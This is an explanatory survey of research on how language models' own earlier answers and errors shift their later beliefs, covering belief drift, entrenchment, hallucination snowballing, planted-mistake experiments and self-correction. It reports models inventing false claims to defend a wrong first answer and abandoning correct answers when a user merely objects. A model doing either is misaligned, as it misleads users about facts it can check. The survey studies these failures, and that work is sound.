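Suppose a model's belief in A is 0.6, and it has a 0.6 chance of giving an answer that would move that belief to 0.8 and a 0.4 chance of giving one that would move it to 0.5. Its expected belief after reading its answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Before sampling anything, the model could work out that reading its own answer will raise its belief in A by 0.08 on average, even though the answer brings no new evidence about A.

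A language model can drift like this even though its probabilities always add up to 1. In the second case, the model gives A a probability of 0.6 as its first answer and 0.68 as its second. These are consistent as predictions about a list of answers, but they can't both be the model's belief about a single, unchanged question.

The martingale property doesn't rule out self-delusion. In prize-or-frog, the deluded model's belief that the prize is in box 1 goes to 1 if it picks box 1 and to 0 if it picks box 2. The average is still ½, so the model satisfies the property even though its certainty is unjustified in both cases. Requiring the model to treat its choice as an intervention is stricter, because its belief must then stay at ½ whichever box it picks. A test for drift detects a consistent shift in one direction but misses overreactions that cancel out on average.

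### Early tests with coin flips and simulated patients

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) was the first paper to test language models for the martingale property. Several earlier papers had argued that in-context learning, where a model makes predictions from examples in its prompt, is approximate Bayesian inference. If so, the model's predictions should have this property whenever the order of the examples doesn't matter.

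Falck and colleagues motivate their work with a drug trial of 100 patients, 50 of whom have finished treatment. A company might ask a model to simulate the other 50 and then decide whether to continue. The simulated patients add no information to the real data, so the prediction for the next patient, averaged over many simulations, should stay the same. If the average shifts, the model has changed its prediction just by querying itself, which they call an introspective hallucination.

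Researchers gave models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 data from a known source, had them continue the series, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. With 50 flips of a biased coin in the prompt, most models stayed within the expected range over 25 further flips, though GPT-4 often didn't. Models left the range more often over 100 flips. With 100 numbers from a bell curve in the prompt, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range within 50 further numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

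The failures over long runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small chance p of slipping at each step, its chance of slipping at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At p = 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore restricted most of their checks to short runs and removed outliers. The failures on bell-curve data are harder to explain as occasional slips, but all these tests use artificial data and outdated models.

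### Answering the same question again and again

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. In its method, prompted predictive resampling, a model writes a long list of answers to one question in a single context. At each step, the researchers read the probability of every option directly from the model's output. The usual way of measuring agreement instead starts a fresh context for each sample.

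When Llama 3.1 8B answered common-sense questions in this way, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of answers gradually comes to summarise the model's own uncertainty. A model that puts most of its probability on one option will mostly repeat it, while one that spreads its probability more evenly will produce a mixture, and later predictions follow the pattern. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

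The pattern is the reverse of Falck and colleagues' coin experiment, where short runs mostly passed and long ones drifted. This is probably because the coin experiment started with 50 real outcomes in the context, so a few generated ones made little difference. Kim and colleagues' lists start empty, so the model's first few answers are its only context besides the question.

They prompted Llama to assign a probability to each option, draw 100 answers independently and ignore the ones it had already written, so the result is limited evidence about normal use. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would never change its probabilities. The early drift is therefore also a failure to follow instructions, and the later stability may come partly from copying the mixture of letters already in the list.

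To shorten the drift, Kim and colleagues tried putting "seed answers" in the prompt. They asked the model the question normally in separate contexts, took up to five of its answers and inserted them before the list. Five seeds removed most of the early drift. They also fine-tuned the model with a loss that pulls early predictions towards later ones:

loss = H( p̂ at step k₂, p̂ at step k₁ ), with k₁ < k₂

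Here p̂ is the model's average prediction over several runs that continue from the same point in the list, and H is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. k₁ and k₂ count answers from that point, up to six ahead. Training treats the later prediction as a fixed target, so it changes only the earlier one. If the remaining divergence between two steps is ε, the average probability of any answer can differ between them by at most √(ε/2), or 0.1 for ε = 0.02. The loss doesn't use correct answers. Fine-tuning greatly reduced drift in Llama and in OLMo 3 7B, and adding seeds reduced it further.

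The table gives Llama's accuracy, followed by its calibration error, on 200 common-sense questions, 200 science questions and 100 general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Common sense | Science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0%, 0.107 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 61.2%, 0.246 |
| Answer list, no seeds | 50.0%, 0.127 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 46.0%, 0.176 |
| Answer list, five seeds | 78.0%, 0.197 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 61.2%, 0.128 |
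| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0%, 0.114 | 81.5%, 0.194 | 62.3%, 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0%, 0.067 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 62.2%, 0.157 |

Without seeds, the list gave much worse answers than asking the model directly, with accuracy 28 points lower on common-sense questions. That gap makes it hard to accept Kim and colleagues' description of the distribution a model settles into as its "true" belief. The long instructions may have caused some of the loss. Seeds restored accuracy to the ordinary level, as we might expect, since they put the model's ordinary answers into the prompt.

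Fine-tuning had a mixed effect on calibration. Compared with an ordinary question, it lowered calibration error on all three sets with five seeds but raised it on two of them with one seed. The researchers acknowledge that less drift doesn't reliably mean better calibration. They intend fine-tuning to make seeds unnecessary, but all their accuracy and calibration results for fine-tuned models use at least one seed.

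### The Martingale Score

Kim and colleagues' lists contain no reasoning, which is where a model reads most of its own text. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for predictable changes of belief during reasoning. They compare an earlier belief b with a later one on many questions and fit a straight line to the change Δb:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, M is zero apart from sampling error. A positive M means that higher initial beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With M = 0.1, the expected change for a question that starts at 0.8 is 0.05 higher than for one that starts at 0.3.

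The models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. They forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They did each with no special instructions, with a prompt to question their initial beliefs, and with a prompt to argue only for those beliefs.

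With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Debate did better on forecasts, where none of the scores differed significantly from zero. Asking models to question their beliefs barely changed the overall average score, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 without instructions. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason, showed the least entrenchment.

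Higher scores were associated with worse forecasts. Across step-by-step set-ups, a score near zero corresponded to a squared error slightly below 0.25, the error a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. At a score of about 0.04, the models' error was above 0.25. The correlation remained when He and colleagues controlled for the model, the prompt and the method of reasoning. They did not demonstrate such a link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. Contested opinions have no correct answers against which to test it.

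The beliefs in these experiments are GPT-4o's ratings, as an independent observer, of how likely the proposition is after each step in a chain of reasoning. The score therefore measures how the written argument changes GPT-4o's belief, which may differ from the reasoning model's internal confidence. Other judges gave similar ratings, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78 for three models and 0.72 and 0.88 for two people who rated a small sample. Random errors in the judge's first rating probably don't explain the positive scores, because a rating that is too high by chance makes the following change look too low, which lowers M.

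### Beliefs that change through reasoning

A model can have good reason to change its belief without learning anything new about the world. It might give 8,051 a 0.3 probability of being prime and then find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. All the information was available from the start, but the model hadn't done the calculation. Reasoning would be pointless if a model were allowed to change its beliefs only in response to outside evidence.

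The martingale property allows beliefs to change if the changes can't be predicted from the earlier belief. Suppose a model gives each of 100 numbers a 0.3 probability of being prime, and 30 of them are prime. After the model checks them all, its belief is 1 for 30 numbers and 0 for 70. Every belief has changed, but the average is still 0.3. If only 10 numbers are prime, the average falls to 0.1, and the model would have done better to start at 0.1. A predictable change is either a correction the model could have made earlier or an error it could have avoided.

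If a model factors 8,051 correctly in every run, its belief that the number is prime will fall every time, and a test that averages over runs on this one question will show drift. He and colleagues use a regression that averages over many questions, so individual discoveries can cancel out. Kim and colleagues average over runs on the same question, but their models write only letters, which makes it much less plausible that the drift comes from working something out.

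Even across many questions, a predictable change doesn't show whether the earlier or the later belief was wrong. Suppose a model first gives 0.6 to a group of statements of which 80% are true, and raises this to 0.8 after reasoning. It also lowers its estimate from 0.4 to 0.2 for a group of which 20% are true. The Martingale Score is strongly positive, but the mean squared error has dropped from 0.20 to 0.16, because the model was too cautious at first and reasoning corrected this. In the forecasting data, higher scores went with larger errors, so initial caution is probably not the main explanation there. For contested opinions, the score can't distinguish initial caution from entrenchment.

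A model's own answers can also be evidence about the model. Agreement among separate samples often predicts correctness, so a model that sees ten samples agree may reasonably become more confident. That agreement is still evidence about what the model already knows, and it should count only once. An eleventh answer written after reading the first ten isn't independent of them, so it provides much weaker support.

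None of these tests can detect a belief that is wrong from the start and never changes. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 before and after every answer, it satisfies the martingale property, as it would at 0.99. Fine-tuning against drift doesn't correct the error either, because the later prediction used as the target is just as wrong as the earlier one. Kim and colleagues say that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true. A wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample leaves almost no room for drift, so it will usually look coherent.

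## How a model's earlier errors and answers shift its later ones

The martingale property, under which a belief shouldn't drift predictably, is hard to test because it requires repeated estimates of the same belief. A simpler test is to put wrong answers into a model's context, usually as if the model had written them, and count the errors in its next answers. Most models tested so far make more errors after this, and they often become more confident too.

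### Defending a wrong first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that ChatGPT and GPT-4 can support an earlier mistake with a claim that they reject when asked about it separately. They call this hallucination snowballing. In one example, GPT-4 says that 9,677 is not prime and gives 13 × 745 as its factorisation, although that product is 9,685. In a new session, it correctly says that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

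"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions in which a wrong answer can only be justified with a specific false claim. The first set asks whether a prime number is prime, so a model that answers "no" has to invent a factor to support its answer. The second asks whether there was ever a US senator who fits a description that no senator fits, such as having represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania. The third lists twelve flights and asks whether they connect two cities, when no such route exists.

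GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of cases, and ChatGPT in 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues argue from complexity theory that a model can't reliably solve the prime and flight problems while computing a single token. If so, the first word is partly a guess, but it stays in the context, and the explanation that follows has to agree with it to be coherent. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.9%. When the researchers asked about the false claims in a new session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT 67%. The conference version, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), adds Llama 2 70B, which identified 94%.

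These recognition rates may somewhat overstate how well the models can spot their own errors. All the claims are false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would also score well. Checking a proposed factor is also easier than finding one. But GPT-4 would probably not have written most of these claims if it hadn't already given the wrong answer.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures, an early error in the reasoning still snowballed into further claims that the model could identify as false. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't help.

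### Errors in a running total

When a model defends a wrong answer, its error carries over within the same question. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether errors also carry over to later steps of a task when the model could do each step in isolation.

Failures on long tasks usually have several possible causes, because the model may lack knowledge or choose a bad plan. Sinha and colleagues supply both. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the user names one word, and the model has to look up its value and add it to a running total:

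Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ]

Here kₜ is the word at turn t, D[kₜ] is that word's value, and the total starts at S₀ = 0. If the first word is "alarm", worth 88, and the second is "coach", worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57. In the main experiment, the model outputs only the total, with no reasoning.

The researchers score each turn by comparing the new total with the model's previous one. If the model had wrongly given 90 after "alarm", 59 would count as a correct update. One early error therefore doesn't make every later turn wrong, and a model with a constant chance of error would have the same turn accuracy throughout. If that chance were 1%, about half of its runs would still have no errors after 69 turns.

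The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't fully explain these failures. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, which suggests that keeping track of the total is much of the difficulty.

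### Separating errors from length

Turn accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with errors. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the conversation. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If A(t, e) is the accuracy at turn t when a share e of the earlier replies is wrong, the total decline has two parts:

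decline = [ A(1) − A(100, 0) ] + [ A(100, 0) − A(100, e) ]

The first bracket measures the effect of length, since the history contains no errors. The second compares two histories of the same length, so only the errors can explain the difference.

In the smaller models, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning.

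The scoring could exaggerate the effect. A model that noticed an old error and silently returned to the true total would get no credit, because its new total wouldn't follow from the previous one. This is unlikely to matter much here. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six dictionary values in one turn, so they could hardly have re-added a hundred.

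Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks, where it is often unclear which steps are wrong. The researchers searched published notes on AI agents' failed multi-step runs for signs that an agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes. They found such signs in roughly 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. These are loose estimates, since an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

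### Larger models and reasoning

The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

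Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. One possible reason for the steady accuracy is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text. Another is that the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, leaving less to imitate.

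Written reasoning alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect, since Gemma 3 models that were merely prompted to think step by step still did worse after a history with errors. That experiment is harder to interpret, because Gemma stopped reasoning when the earlier turns contained no reasoning. The researchers therefore had to generate artificial reasoning for the whole history and decide what kind of mistake to put in it.

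Prompting the models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma at first, but the checks filled its context window and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better for Gemma 3 12B, but this method suits the task unusually well because the last total contains everything the model needs. It also shortens the context, so the improvement can't all be credited to removing errors.

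### Repeating a wrong answer to the same question

In the running-total task, an earlier answer is rarely right for the current turn. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied repeated questions, where an earlier answer could still be right. A user asks a question, the transcript shows the assistant giving a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without comment. This exchange may occur several times before the model has to generate its own answer. In another version, the user suggests the wrong answer.

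The study tested ten models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In three of the open models, one planted mistake reduced average accuracy over six sets of multiple-choice questions by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%. The larger commercial models also became less accurate on spatial reasoning problems, by an average of 37% after earlier mistakes by the assistant and 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user. On programming problems, the losses were 36% and 45%, though these were problems that each model had failed on its first attempt.

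For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers planted a random wrong option, which the model might never have chosen on its own. If the planted option had no influence, it should account for about a third of the wrong answers on four-option questions. The table shows its actual share on a set of graduate-level science questions, along with the entropy of the models' answers on 50 of those questions, in bits (the maximum for four options is 2).

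| Model | Wrong answers that repeat the planted one, 2 mistakes | The same, 10 mistakes | Entropy, no planted mistake | Entropy, 2 mistakes | Entropy, 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 90% | 1.30 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
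| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that being good at a problem does little to protect a model from the effect of planted mistakes, because accuracy before the mistakes correlated only weakly with accuracy after them. The correlation was weak for most of the open models and for GPT-4.1. With two planted mistakes, however, it was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those models still did clearly better on the problems they had solved more often before.

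The researchers also trained three small models by reinforcement learning on questions with planted mistakes. With three planted mistakes, Gemma 2 2B averaged 63% on social reasoning questions after this training, compared with 25% after the same training without mistakes. Qwen3 4B gained nothing on logical reasoning. The gains didn't reliably carry over to conversations where the model had made the mistakes itself. If the planted answers in training are always wrong, a model could also improve by avoiding any answer it finds in the context, which would hurt when that answer is right.

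### Higher agreement on the wrong answer

The fall in entropy matters more for self-estimates than the loss of accuracy does. The planted mistake makes the answer worse and also changes the answer distribution that confidence comes from, so the worse answer may not come with low confidence to warn a user.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in a fresh conversation and gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4. After several turns in which the transcript names Sydney, it gives Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.05. Agreement among samples rises from 0.6 to 0.95, and entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29. A system that accepts answers with at least 80% agreement would have rejected the right answer at the start and would now accept the wrong one. The model could also say it is 95% sure of Sydney, which would accurately report its new distribution even though that distribution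 is further from the truth.

The entropies in the table exaggerate how certain the models became, because Nam and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two options chooses the likelier one about 98% of the time. A model with an entropy near zero may therefore still be quite uncertain. The direction of the change is still informative, since the researchers used the same temperature with and without the mistakes.

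Earlier correct answers also reduce the variety of a model's later outputs. Given open-ended questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49 different replies in 50 attempts. When the context already contained one of its own replies five times, it averaged eight. GPT-4.1 only dropped from 48 to 46. So for some models, agreement within a conversation partly measures how often an answer has already appeared there.

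### Confidence when the first answer is in view

Agreement and entropy measure confidence indirectly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied confidence estimates themselves in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They used the fact that an experimenter can hide a model's first answer from it by leaving the answer out of the next prompt. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they have just answered.

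When the models could see their first answer, they were more confident in it and less willing to change it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. The earlier argument about guesses predicts this error, since seeing the answer again adds no information.

The same models gave too much weight to criticism. Suppose a model is 70% sure of one of two answers and receives advice from a source that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise its confidence to

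0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

and disagreement should lower it to

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The drop is larger than the rise, but the evidence is equally strong in both cases, because agreement multiplies the odds by four and disagreement divides them by four. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models weighted opposing advice much more heavily than supporting advice, which doesn't fit this rule. A model can therefore be too sure of its answer until somebody objects, and then give it up too easily.

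Newer models differ widely in how they respond to objections. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, in two separate conversations.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after "Are you sure?" | Correct after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
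| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When told "You are wrong!", Claude abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers and corrected 11 of its 69 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned more correct answers after the mild question than after the flat contradiction, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. A user's doubt carries some information, but these prompts contained no reasons and were the same for every question.

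Saadat and Nemzer also asked models to state their confidence from 1 to 100, and concluded that well-calibrated confidence doesn't prevent a model from giving in. Their measure can't support that conclusion. It adds the stated number when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, so a model gets the best expected score by stating 100 whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. Gemini's score of 69.0 is what a model with its accuracy would get by stating 100 every time.

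### Why earlier answers have this effect

A model might repeat errors because it imitates patterns in its context, whoever wrote them. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, found evidence of this with code written by people. They had models complete functions in Python files and used a program to detect simple mistakes, such as unused variables. When a file contained a mistake of a given type, the model's completion was 7 to 200 times more likely to contain one of the same type. This is only a correlation, and some files may make certain mistakes more likely for other reasons. But Gemma's tendency to drop its reasoning when earlier turns have none also looks like imitation, as does Gemini's tendency to repeat a good reply.

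Copying an answer can't explain self-conditioning, because the earlier totals are almost never the right total for the current turn. The model must be picking up something more general. It may infer from the errors that the writer of the text is bad at arithmetic and continue accordingly, much as a model that imitates an expert infers hidden knowledge from the expert's choices. Sinha and colleagues lean towards something like this when they compare the effect to a drift in personality. Their experiment doesn't rule out that the model is instead imitating a looser pattern, in which totals don't follow from one another. One way to test between these explanations would be to plant spelling mistakes and see whether the arithmetic gets worse.

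The most natural reading of snowballing, where the explanation has to fit the first word, is that the model commits to its own answer. The choice-supportive bias also suggests commitment, but it would appear too if the model treated any answer in the prompt as evidence. If commitment causes the boost in confidence, the boost should shrink when the prompt attributes the same answer to another model, whereas it should persist if the text alone causes it.

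Nam and colleagues come close to this comparison by presenting an answer as either the assistant's or the user's. On 56 controversial claims, the three commercial models switched to the opposite of their usual position 28% of the time when that opposite position was presented as their own earlier answer, and 18% when it was presented as the user's view. The difference could reflect commitment or repetition, because the assistant's supposed answer appeared twice in the prompt and the user's view only once. On mathematics and programming problems, the user's suggestion did at least as much harm as the assistant's mistakes. A wrong answer can evidently affect a model without being presented as the model's own, though presenting it that way may add to the effect.

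Reasoning helped in the running-total task, but it does not always keep a model's earlier errors and answers from affecting its later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering in Nam and colleagues' tests and still lost accuracy after planted mistakes. Another reasoning model, o1-preview, showed the choice-supportive bias. In the running-total task, the Qwen3 models could ignore their earlier totals and work from the dictionary. A model that is asked the same hard question again sees its old answer and may have no equally easy way to check it.

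## Detecting and stopping an error that reinforces itself

To correct its own mistake, a model has to notice it and then write something better, and it may notice the mistake but fail to fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds a third ability, finding where the mistake is, and reports that Claude detected 10% of its errors while GPT-3.5 detected 82%. These rates mean little unless we also know how often each model flagged correct answers as wrong.

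A self-check can also share the error it is supposed to find. If it uses the same context that produced the answer, a mistake in that context can affect both. If it uses the same weights, it has the same gaps in knowledge.

### When a self-check adds to answer likelihood

Asking a model whether its answer is right takes a second pass, which is worthwhile only if the verdict predicts correctness better than the probability the model already gave the answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using one set of questions on school science and another on common misconceptions. He scored each multiple-choice option by the average or the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. He then showed the model the option with the highest average and used P(True) as the self-check. The table gives AUROCs.

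| Model | Science: average | Science: self-check | Science: sum | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: self-check | Misconceptions: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
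| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On science questions, the self-check did clearly better than both likelihood scores in three of the five models. On questions about misconceptions, it did worse than the summed likelihood score in all five, and TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The difference may arise because models that have learned a false belief tend to endorse it when asked. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two question sets also differ in other ways.

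The summed score is also used to select the answers it rates, so the columns don't cover exactly the same answers. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered only the 80% of science questions with the highest confidence, it was wrong on 27.1% of them with the self-check and 23.5% with the summed score. The self-check ranked answers better, but the answers selected by the summed score were probably right more often to begin with.

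### The state just after the answer

If a model always picks its most probable answer, it can't use those probabilities to tell that the answer is wrong, because the answer it picked always has the highest one. Error detection needs a second evaluation that can disagree with the first. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such an evaluation in Gemma 3 27B at the line break after the answer, where an earlier study had found the signal behind the model's confidence ratings. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each of its answers right or wrong, and then answered again.

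Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. About 18% of the answers it approved were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers. A rejection is therefore worth acting on, but an approval adds little evidence that an answer is right. Gemma was better at judging wrong answers supplied by the researchers, even plausible ones, than its own. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues' models judged smaller models' answers better than their own.

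Among the wrong answers, token probabilities didn't predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481). Gemma's stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.737), and a probe at the line break predicted it very well (0.958), even though the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict until later. The probe predicts Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct, so it is just as good at predicting when Gemma will approve a mistake.

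The researchers also applied the earlier study's patching method to error detection. Restoring only the line break's activations recovered about 74% of the ability that Gemma lost without the answer's tokens. Removing only those activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

Gemma was much worse at correcting errors than at detecting them. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved, but in both groups only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which changes would succeed, and the probe did only somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614 over 856 changed answers. A developer could therefore use the signal to decide which answers need correcting, but it is a poor guide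 to whether Gemma can correct them itself.

### A wrong draft in the context

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, studied how seeing a failed attempt affects a model's next attempt. They gave reasoning models a problem and a wrong draft solution, and told them to check the draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. The study covers eleven models and eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The proprietary models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini Pro, did only the mathematics.

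The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so a model was sometimes given its own draft and sometimes another model's. The researchers kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions. A second attempt is most useful on such problems, but the losses would probably be smaller over a full benchmark.

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics, and often more on the other tasks. The strongest models lost less. On one set of 21 competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. The table shows accuracy on the science questions. The last column compares a model's accuracy when it judged the draft incorrect with its accuracy on the same questions without a draft.

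| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Change when the model rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% | 44.1% | −9.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% | 32.1% | −19.8 points |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% | 64.9% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 50.3% | +5.7 points |
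| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% | 54.9% | −12.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 20.5% | 38.2% | −12.2 points |

On these four-option questions, all six models did worse with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. The label should have helped, because ruling out one option would raise even a random guesser's accuracy from 25% to 33%. On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did benefit from the label, perhaps because ruling out an option is more useful when the answer depends on a single fact.

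The last column shows that a model can detect an error and still fail to correct it in the same response. GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the draft but still lost almost 20 points. The Nemotron models recovered fully or almost fully, and Nemotron-32B even improved from 80.4% to 85.7% on the 21 competition problems. Cheng and colleagues don't know why the model families differ but suggest looking at their training. The comparison overstates how well the models recover, because it includes only the runs in which they reached the right verdict.

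### Solutions that keep the draft's structure

The Game of 24 made it possible to measure how much of a rejected draft remains in the next attempt. The player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. A program can write any such expression as a tree and count the changes needed to turn one tree into another.

For the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8, the draft might be (8 + 4) × (7 − 1), which equals 72. The solution (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) differs from it by one operation, while the solution 8 × 4 − 7 − 1 has a different structure and is further from the draft.

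After reading a wrong draft, models wrote expressions noticeably closer to it than the ones they wrote without a draft. This was generally true even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong or when the model itself had rejected it. Removing the sentence from the prompt that allowed models to reuse sound ideas didn't change the pattern.

The first solution above is correct, so closeness isn't an error in itself. But it indicates how a rejected draft can still do harm. The model discards the draft's conclusion but keeps searching near it, which works only if there is a solution nearby.

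### Asking the model to look again

The simplest way to correct an answer is to ask the model to review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback, as summarised in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some of the gains in earlier work had depended on the answer key.

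Stav and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 illustrate how much an answer key can inflate such gains. When the model reviewed its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice questions, it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. If a researcher had used the key to stop the model from revising right answers, accuracy would have risen to 47.75%, even though the model would have been no better at finding its own mistakes.

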